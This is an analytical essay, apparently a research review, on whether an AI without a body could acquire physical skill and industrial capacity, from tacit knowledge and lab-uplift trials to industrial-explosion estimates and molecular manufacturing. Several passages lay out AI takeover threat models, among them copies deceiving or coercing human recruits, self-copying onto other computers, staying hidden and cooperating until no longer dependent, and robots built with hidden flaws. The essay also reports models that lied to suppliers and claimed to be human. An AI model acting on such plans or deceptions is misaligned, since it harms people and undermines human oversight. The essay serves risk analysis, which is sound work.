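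GAO puts much of the blame on management. The new Fogbank plant opened a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and the NNSA had moved money away from work at the pilot plant that might have revealed the problems earlier. Without these mistakes, the NNSA might have relearned the process on schedule. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the anti-nuclear-weapons group Nukewatch, argues that recovering Fogbank only required giving it some priority. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of what the NNSA then expected the whole programme to cost. The Fogbank case therefore supports Dennis's view that lost skill slows a programme without stopping it, at least when a government has the money, staff and equipment to try again.

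Good records help preserve weapons knowledge. Workers at Rocky Flats, a now-closed weapons plant, documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos still uses those documents (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). An earlier effort at Los Alamos sought to collect blueprints, manufacturing records and test data, though arms control advocates thought much of this knowledge was better forgotten (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one factor that would make disarmament harder to reverse. An AI trained on public text would not have seen the secret records.

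### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of how much AI advice helps people who lack practical skill in biology. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had hardly any laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

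The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for stages of an advanced procedure with potential for misuse. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The study's main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

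| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Almost everyone failed, and access to AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The AI group had one fewer success than the other group. The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

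To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could plausibly be anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent. The AI group also got further before failing. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them.

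AI was most useful where step-by-step instructions were enough, as in growing cells, which people with AI did successfully about six days sooner. It was less useful for choosing pieces of DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique instead of describing it. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

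The cell-growing results also weaken the case that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. Specialists had expected the task to be hard to learn without a teacher, since it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells by sight, but more than half of the internet-only group learned it. Evidently, people can learn some skills from videos and repeated attempts that they would normally pick up from a mentor.

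The trial provides much less evidence about experts, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. It also can't show what later models would do, because GPT-5 became available to the participants only about two weeks before the end, and the models of 2026 are far more capable. It did not test whether beginners could set up a laboratory or obtain materials, because Hong and colleagues provided both. The beginners decided throughout what to ask and whether to follow the advice, and two fifths of them never showed the AI a picture of their work.

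### Borrowed hands and automated laboratories

An AI pursuing its own project would give the orders, and it could hire trained people instead of beginners. An experiment that OpenAI described in December 2025 came closer to this. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine laboratory procedure, and scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio tested them and reported the results, which GPT-5 used in its next proposals. OpenAI said the best version was 79 times as efficient as the original. GPT-5 improved the work of experienced scientists without any hands-on experience of its own, although this was a company's account of its own model, and the procedure was a familiar one with quick, measurable results.

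An AI can direct people less effectively when nobody knows which details matter. The laser builders thought their transformer was unimportant, so a technician reporting to an AI would probably not have mentioned it. Cameras and instruments would help, but the AI would have to know where to point them. The technician might also supply skill without anyone noticing, for example by discarding a sample that looks wrong, and the AI could unknowingly lose that skill if it later moved the work to someone less experienced.

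Automated laboratories avoid some of the need for unwritten skill, because a machine does the same thing each time and can record the conditions. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's robots to run. Over six rounds, this work reduced the cost of making a test protein by 40 per cent from the best previous result. The robots handled small amounts of liquid in standard plates, while people prepared supplies and loaded the machines. A new kind of experiment might need equipment that nobody has automated, and somebody would have to build and adjust it first.

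Automated laboratories can also misidentify what they make. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists reviewed the data and concluded that it had made none, and that its software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. Robots had done the physical work, but the project still lacked an experienced chemist's judgment in identifying the products.

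### Can an AI become skilled without practice?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this problem affects nearly every field. Reed thinks an intelligence explosion inside a data centre would only make AI better at passing tests, whereas many people expect it to make AI better than humans at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

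Reed claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. The internet is full of computer code, which is the product of programming, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training an AI on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) similarly argues that AI needs data stored in people's brains, and that better algorithms can't learn from data that isn't there.

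Reed argues that even if a superintelligence learned much more from each example, that wouldn't help where there are no examples. Reed thinks simulated practice fails too, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is grading it correctly. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Some information, such as how customers or opponents will respond, doesn't exist until someone acts. Reed doubts that a future model could design a better military drone without advice from soldiers or the chance to watch its first prototypes crash.

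The AI could perhaps leave the data centre with little practical skill and learn very quickly on the job. Reed answers that the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method was best. This answer is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a learning method developed on programming and mathematics might work tolerably well elsewhere, and it would only have to be good enough to get started.

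History also suggests that practice in one field carries over to others. Nobody had practised building an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project. Dennis points out that its scientists gained that skill during the work, using what they already knew from experimental physics, chemistry and even amateur radio. They did need practice, as Reed would expect, but much of it came from other fields. An AI already working in many laboratories and factories would have more experience to carry over than one that had worked only with text and code, and Reed expects companies to put AI into such places to collect data.

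The ability to copy an AI also poses a challenge to Reed's argument. A skill can disappear when the last human expert retires, as nearly happened with Fogbank, but every copy of an AI can have what one of them has learned. The British laser builders hid their methods from each other, which copies of an AI would have no reason to do. In the trial, 53 people learned to grow cells with help from AI, but the models did not pass one person's discoveries on to the next. A system that pooled their experience might have spared later learners many of the same mistakes.

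Copying reduces how often an AI has to practise a skill, but a person or machine still has to learn it the first time. Suppose a skill takes 20,000 hours of practice, about ten years of full-time work. If 1,000 robots could divide the practice equally and share everything they learned, they would finish in 20 hours. But if the skill takes 50 week-long rounds of trial and error, and each round depends on the result of the last, learning it would take almost a year with either 1,000 robots or a million.

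## From a computer to an industrial base

An AI that starts with one internet-connected computer has no robots to practise with. It would have to earn money, pay people to do physical work, and use what they build to make more equipment. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that such an AI could become independent of human infrastructure. To do that, it would also need an industry that makes its own spare parts.

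### Earning money and hiring people

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks these first steps would not require a superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he considers AIs that can do whatever a remote worker can, and no more. He argues that training the first such AI would take so much computing power that its developer could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

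The AI's copies could earn money by trading or doing research, then recruit people with promises, deception or threats. Their human allies would rent servers and buy property, so the AIs' headquarters would officially belong to humans and the authorities would find it hard to act. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilization and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people, and should therefore worry about AIs even if they have no bodies.

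The comparison shows that a body isn't essential, but running the hundreds of millions of copies requires the developer's computers. An AI on one rented machine would have to pay for its second copy, and each copy would earn less as their number grew. A hundred million extra traders can't all make a trader's salary, because much of what one trader wins another loses. If every company can run a similar AI, competition will push the price of its work down towards the cost of the computing. An AI would earn most while it could do something that other people's AIs couldn't.

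So far, AIs have run only very small businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be human. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company that ran the experiment with Anthropic, did the physical work, such as restocking.

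By December 2025, newer models and better tools had made the business profitable, and it had branches in New York and London, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Customers could still manipulate the AI, and it still made legal mistakes, such as offering less than California's minimum wage when it tried to hire a security guard.

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one human who tried it made $844. But every model had some runs in which it lost track of its orders and never recovered. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a later version that simulates a year with about $8,000, partly by lying to suppliers and not paying refunds it had promised. Andon Labs estimates a good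 player could make about $63,000.

It would take 80,000 businesses as successful as that one to pay for the plutonium plants in the Nth Country Experiment, whose cost C. R. Henry estimated at the equivalent of roughly $600 million today. An AI would do better selling software or research, which it can produce without anyone restocking a machine. The shop experiments are more useful as evidence about dealing with people. Claude lost money mainly because customers took advantage of it, and an AI that hires strangers for a secret project will meet people who try to do the same.

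An AI would also need somewhere to run that its owner can't switch off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models could copy themselves onto other computers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it found that success rates on these tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The Institute cautions that the tests are simplified and that models would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Completing every step in a row is also harder than completing most of them separately. An AI with a 60 per cent chance at each of five steps would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. The models of 2026 are more capable, so the 2025 figures probably understate what AIs can do now.

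### Keeping the computers running

Copying itself gives an AI more computers to run on, but people still have to maintain them. AI Impacts argues that because of this dependence, an AI that killed everyone would doom itself. Power stations have human staff and many parts that break. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for making new ones is among the most complicated in the world. Only a few companies, in different countries, can do each step, and much of their engineers' knowledge is tacit, which other firms have struggled to copy.

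AI Impacts accepts that an AI might learn to do all this itself. But it would have to test its skills before getting rid of the people who already have them, because otherwise its survival would depend on work it had never done. People would notice the tests, because a chip factory or a private electricity grid is much harder to hide than an AI's goals. The AI could try to persuade or coerce the existing workers instead, but there are very many of them, in countries with different governments and beliefs.

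One reader complained that the post never considers the AI's point of view, and so overlooks obvious ways around the problem. The complaint is partly fair. If killing everyone today would also destroy the AI, a competent AI could work that out as easily as AI Impacts did, and would wait. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, where the AI relies on human infrastructure until it can manage alone.

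Other critics think waiting would be the hardest part. Hijacked home computers are a poor substitute for a data centre, so the AI would need equipment that people knowingly maintain for it, and the easiest way to get that is to be useful to them. While it waited, people might discover its plans, and other AIs with different aims might appear, some of which would defend humans. These critics conclude that cooperating would serve the AI better than fighting. But an AI with hostile aims could also cooperate while periodically checking whether it still needed to.

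In Yudkowsky and Soares's reply, the AI therefore depends on people for a while, and during that time people can cut off its power or refuse to sell it parts. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how long this period would last. That depends on how much of its own equipment an industry can make and how fast the industry can grow.

### Machines that make machines

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann explained how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. His machine had a set of instructions and three working parts. One part built whatever the instructions described, another copied the instructions, and the third made the other two act in the right order. The machine followed its instructions to build the new machine, then copied them into it. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

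Von Neumann's machine took finished components from its surroundings, but a real industry has to make its components, the tools that make them and the materials for both. The share of parts, materials and energy that such a system can produce for itself is called closure.

In 1980 a team working for NASA designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself out of lunar soil. The first factory would weigh about 100 tonnes and take a year to make another. The team thought the factory could realistically make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, light components that are very hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings.

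The missing 4 per cent matters more as the factories multiply. At 96 per cent closure, a new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes of imports. After ten annual doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and doubling them again would take 4,096 tonnes of imports. If Earth sent only 4 tonnes a year, only one factory could be added on the Moon each year, however many were already there. A supplier of a small but essential part can therefore limit or stop the growth of the whole system.

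Chips are the hardest part to make without outside help. A factory for advanced chips costs around $20 billion. The machines that print the finest patterns come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, and each contains about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Even experienced chipmakers take years to start production in a new place. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production at the end of 2024, after bringing in skilled workers from Taiwan. An AI could stockpile chips because they are small and light, but it would need a bigger stockpile every time its industry doubled.

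### How fast an automated economy could double

Governments record what each industry buys from the others. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses these records to estimate how fast production could grow once AI and robots do all the work. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in which machines do the labour of building more machines. Damon Binder is a physicist by training and works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He gives the details in a series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which grew out of a project that Karnofsky started.

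Binder begins with American tables from 2017 that cover about 400 industries. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of the metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict, to within about two per cent, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

Binder then adds how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how fast they wear out. He replaces the workers with robots and computers, which he treats as more equipment that the economy has to produce. A $30,000 robot working round the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Finally he supposes that industry puts everything it makes back into production. For each product:

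output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount in use as equipment

A made-up industry with only one product shows how this works. Suppose it has equipment worth $100 million and makes $90 million worth of new equipment a year. It uses up $25 million of that in production and needs $10 million to replace what wears out. The remaining $55 million is new capacity, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.55 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, which is 1.26 years here. (The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

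A shortage in one of the 400 industries can hold up the others, so growth depends on the mix. Von Neumann also showed how to find the highest rate at which all of them can grow together. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery has about 16 times its present share of output and basic metals have 11 times theirs. The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds more realistic assumptions, each on top of the ones before.

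| Assumption | Doubling time, plants used as now | Doubling time, plants staffed round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to start work, and buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
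| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The present economy grows much more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers. A second factory is of little use without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, an economy with its plants staffed round the clock would still double in about a year and a half, before counting delays and consumption. Oil is a bigger problem than the price of robots and computing, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years.

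These figures all describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no present economy has. The United States, for example, makes many consumer goods but few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast the present economy could grow while keeping living standards where they are. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. With realistic delays, its output takes about four years to double. The next doubling takes only about two years, because by then the economy has the machinery it lacked at the start. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

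Binder also considers a simpler case, closer to that of an AI with limited funds. Each year, investors put a fixed share of American output into a separate, fully automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 per cent, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, it still doubles in about twelve, because the industry's own growth soon matters more than the size of the investment. But 0.1 per cent of American output is about $30 billion a year. The calculation also assumes that the automated industry can make everything it needs from the start, which a small one could not do.

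Some readers of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought he had underestimated the difficulty of making chips. One commented that advanced chips could easily become the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that an economy can make up for slow construction by starting more factories early. He also admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by counting chipmaking as part of a larger industry.

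The objection has force because more money can't always speed up production when one company in the supply chain makes the critical machine. But 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says production of AI chips is already doubling roughly every year with human workers. Some of that growth comes from factories that used to make other chips, and that shift can't continue indefinitely.

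### Faster than once a year

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder relaxes his earlier assumption that an automated economy would use the methods of 2017, and considers other methods that industry uses now or used in the past. Such an economy could leave out offices and driver's cabs. It could also build cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine designed to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of a much bigger economy. Some older methods could be useful again. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be worthwhile if robots were cheap. Together, these changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

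Delays matter more the faster the economy grows. If a factory takes six months to build and the economy doubles every two years, the wait slows growth only a little. If the economy could otherwise double every two months, the wait would largely determine the growth rate, and making the factory more productive would hardly help.

Binder's fastest estimate is for electricity alone, and it assumes decades of engineering progress. The estimate depends on the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. A solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to make and generates 10 units a day has a payback time of ten days. A power system built from such panels could not double in less than about a week, even if energy were the only limit.

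Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. Binder considers thin plastic sheets that last only a year, with batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. He calculates a minimum doubling time of about 16 days, counting the factories that make all this and the time it takes to build them.

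This is a lower bound for one industry. An economy can't double its output of everything in 16 days unless every other essential industry can also grow that fast. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could, but robots and chips might be slower. He finds their growth rates much harder to estimate from basic physics. Some of the technology, including the type of solar cell, is not yet in large-scale use.

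Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach similar doubling times by rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a "rough research note". They divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. They estimate that this would double workers' productivity, that better management of firms would triple output, and that people who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

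This stage needs no robots, so it matters for an AI without a body. However, the tenfold estimate is optimistic, because it depends on raising the average worker to the level of the best and the average firm to the level of the top firms. Some of those differences come from better equipment or location, which advice can't supply.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. One of their two methods starts from the value that American factories add in a year, which is about half the value of their equipment. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which they expect round-the-clock operation and better management to shorten.

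The last stage relies on molecular manufacturing, which might let tiny machines copy themselves much faster than factories can. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a guide to how fast this copying could eventually become. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. Animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but unlike an industrial base, they don't have to make steel or computer chips.

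### A million times bigger

A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the time required depends on how long each doubling lasts.

| Length of each doubling | Time for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|
| Four years, then two, then one year each | 24 years |
| One year | 20 years |
| Four to eight months | 7 to 13 years |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 6 years |
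| 16 days | 320 days |

The row with the shrinking doubling time is based on another of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of the robot population to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They have no reliable data for robots and take this range from other industries. The table uses three doublings.

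The millionfold case applies to something that starts small. An automated site that uses one megawatt, about as much as 800 American homes, would use twice as much electricity as the United States does now after growing a millionfold. The American electricity supply could not grow that much on Earth, because it would then exceed all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

An AI that began with $1 billion worth of equipment and doubled it every year would need five to six years to reach $45 billion, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. It would need about 15 years to match the $34 trillion of equipment, buildings and infrastructure that American industry uses. But $1 billion would pay for only about a twentieth of an advanced chip factory, so for at least the first several doublings, the AI would have to buy its chips from people. It would probably have to buy many other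 things too, and it could grow only as fast as people were willing to sell to it.

### What could slow it down

Economists have long argued that the tasks machines can't do will limit how fast an economy grows. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, the least productive tasks limit total output however productive the others become. If automation continues at roughly its historical pace, the model eventually produces explosive growth, but output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

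Binder thinks weak links would matter less in an industrial explosion, because workers could move to the tasks that still needed them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's result, because they assume that automation spreads gradually, while Binder asks what would happen once AI can do nearly everything. Trammell and Korinek also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production.

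Binder's answer works for a society in which people and machines cooperate, but not for an AI that aims to get rid of people. If humans still do one task in 20, the AI needs them, however much its factories produce. It becomes independent only after it has automated every task its survival depends on, including rare ones such as repairing a damaged transformer.

Governments might also refuse to allow so many robots. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one country forbids the robots, another can get rich by allowing them. If economies double every year, a country two years ahead could also make four times as many weapons as its rival. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a race, even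 if they were slower to develop AGI.

Countries have sometimes turned down a military advantage, though, as Italy and Sweden did with nuclear weapons. Robots would be more tempting than bombs because they would also make a country rich, but Binder's tables can't show what governments will decide. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

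Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are similarly cautious in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They reviewed nine arguments against a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

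An AI acting without permission would also have to stay hidden. Iraq's hidden nuclear sites show that a big industrial project can stay secret, at least when a government is protecting it. But after ten doublings, the one-megawatt site would use about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The electricity company and the suppliers of steel and machinery would know about it long before then. Faster doubling would give others less time to react, but it would also require more construction at once.

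An AI might avoid the problem by expanding openly. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work to make AIs numerous and powerful, because it will be profitable, and to put them in charge of robots, factories and perhaps weapons. He also says AIs could help people manufacture robots with hidden flaws that would later let the AIs take control. Inspectors would see factories that their own governments had approved. This is a more plausible route to an industrial base than a secret factory, but the AI would start with an industry that people had built for it.

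## Inventions that might need little industry

If an AI could grow what it needed from air, water and sunlight, it would not have to take over existing factories or wait for its own factories to multiply. The strongest versions of the hypothesis therefore rely on technology nobody has built. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material and a robot requires chips, but an invention nobody has thought of yet might require neither. This claim is hard to attack because critics can't name an ingredient the AI would lack, but supporters can't show that the invention would work either.

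### Molecular manufacturing

The best-developed candidate is molecular manufacturing, which the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 and developed in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until they react. Drexler suggested that tiny mechanical arms could hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, building solid objects a few atoms at a time. A factory of such arms could make many things, including another factory.

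A microscopic machine that copies itself could multiply into a factory. If it weighed as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, it would need about 50 doublings to become a kilogram of machines (2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵). That would take seven weeks at one doubling a day. At one doubling every twenty minutes, as in some bacteria, it would take 17 hours, though no real population keeps up that rate for long, because food runs short. The AI would need a well-equipped laboratory to build the first machine, but no industry.

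In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, the first machines consist of proteins that commercial laboratories make to order. These machines build tougher ones, which run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air, so the AI needs no mines or steelworks. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thinks it would probably find a better method.

Drexler's work later moved away from machines that operate in the open. According to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to promote nanotechnology, more recent studies, including one he wrote with Chris Phoenix in 2004, emphasise the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. A desktop factory would presumably need power and purified ingredients, so an AI that owned one would still depend on whoever supplied them.

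In 2003 the US Congress asked for an independent judgment of whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture things. A committee answered in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). In self-assembly, molecules that fit together join up by themselves, as the parts of a bacterial ribosome will do in a test tube. Manufacturers already used it for membranes and simple medical sensors. But it has no way to correct mistakes, so it fails for complicated products. If each part has a probability p of going in wrongly and the product has N parts, then:

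chance of a perfect product = (1 − p)ᴺ

If one part in a million goes wrong, a product with a thousand parts comes out perfect 99.9 per cent of the time. With a million parts the chance falls to 37 per cent, and with ten million it is about 1 in 22,000. Living cells cope with errors by checking their work, repairing it and replacing what fails, and a molecular factory would need an equivalent.

The committee gave no verdict on Drexler's more ambitious factories. It accepted that his arguments used established science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps, and it concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and the tools for building these structures didn't exist. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's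 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to modern studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, but launching a satellite took another 54 years and the resources of a superpower, and nobody has built a space elevator.

### What laboratories have managed

The Foresight Institute says nobody has suggested a flaw in Drexler's analysis. Even if that is true, some problems appear only when people try to build what he describes, and very few people have tried.

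The most direct attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They wanted to build with diamond and similar materials because these are strong and stiff. They planned to place a few atoms first, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel. They expected to complete these steps by 2023 and factories to go on sale by 2030. The collaboration published about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, all theory or simulation.

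One of these articles simulated a tool for leaving a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small holds the atoms through chemical bonds, so it can't simply release them. In the simulations, the better version of the tool failed in four attempts out of five, and two tools that touched could also fuse. A later and more detailed simulation found that the tool worked every time, so it was unsettled even in theory how reliable the tool would be.

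Only one laboratory took on the experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, joined the project after criticising Drexler's ideas in a published debate. From 2008 his team spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of the surface. Because they couldn't see the surface well enough to place atoms on it, they moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and made a tiny switch they could flip by pressing on it. The collaboration gradually ended in the early 2010s without having placed any carbon atoms on diamond.

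Ten months of work in one laboratory is weak evidence about what a large programme could achieve, but better evidence about the kind of obstacle theorists overlook. The collaboration had calculated in detail whether its tool would release the atoms, but the experiment stalled because diamond is hard to clean and the microscope's tip was hard to repair.

Enthusiasts have underestimated the difficulty of molecular manufacturing before. In the mid-1990s Drexler suggested 2015 as a rough date for it, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. They were predicting what human researchers would do, so their mistake doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail. But the claim that a superintelligence would find the problem easy also depends on an estimate of its difficulty, and that estimate could also be too low.

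Work on other kinds of molecular machine has gone better. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to chemists who had built molecular lifts, muscles and axles. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down when the surrounding chemicals change. By 2004 Australian physicists could insert single phosphorus atoms at chosen points in silicon, and by 2022 they had made a small working circuit with a similar technique. But these circuits are nearly flat, and Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used such probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

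Progress has been fastest with proteins. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington used computers to design proteins that assembled themselves into axles and rings. The axles seemed to turn inside the rings, but only from the random jostling of heat, and in no particular direction. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. The proteins are soft and work in water, so they are closer to the first machines in Yudkowsky's scenario than to the tougher ones that would replace industry.

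### Could it work the first time?

An AI with only an internet connection could not run Moriarty's experiments itself, and *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that it could not skip them either. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already measured how every component behaves, which nobody has done for a self-copying nanomachine. The AI would need first-rate laboratories to build prototypes and report exactly how each one failed. It would struggle to disguise this as other research because it needs data about nanomachines in particular. The essay concludes that people could probably delay such machines by years if they wanted to, though less easily once robots and automated factories can do the laboratories' work.

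One reader replied that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to dismiss AlphaFold. The reader added that a designer has an easier job than AlphaFold, because a designer can choose proteins that fold unusually predictably, while AlphaFold has to handle whatever proteins evolution produced. Baker's work supports this second point, although his group still makes its designs in the laboratory to find out which ones work.

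Another reader argued that humans depend on constant testing because they make so many errors, and that a more careful mind could combine many weak clues into a firm conclusion. It could also allow for its own ignorance, as engineers do when they make a bridge stronger than it should need to be. People built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them, as Drexler has pointed out, but they also learned from the ones that fell down.

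The more unmeasured details a design depends on, the more accurately the AI would have to guess each one. If a design relies on 50 such details and the AI guesses each correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is 7.7 per cent. At 99 per cent per detail the chance is 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 95 per cent. The AI could also order 50 different designs. If each had a 7.7 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 98 per cent. But designs from one mind are not independent, because a single wrong belief about how the parts behave could ruin all of them.

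The AI wouldn't have to succeed on the first attempt. It could keep sending orders to a laboratory, learning from each one, as long as nobody became suspicious. Its success would then depend on how many rounds it needed and how long each took.

Supporters also point out that every living cell is full of molecular machines. A cell copies itself without a factory and lives on simple ingredients, so Drexler's general idea does not break any law of physics. But a cell's parts are soft, random jostling moves many of them around, and they fail so often that the cell is always repairing and recycling them. Drexler's machines would get their extra power from being stiff and precise, and cells are no evidence that anyone can build machines like that. The more the AI's machines resembled living cells, the surer we could be that they were possible, but the less reason we would have to expect them to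 do things that cells can't.

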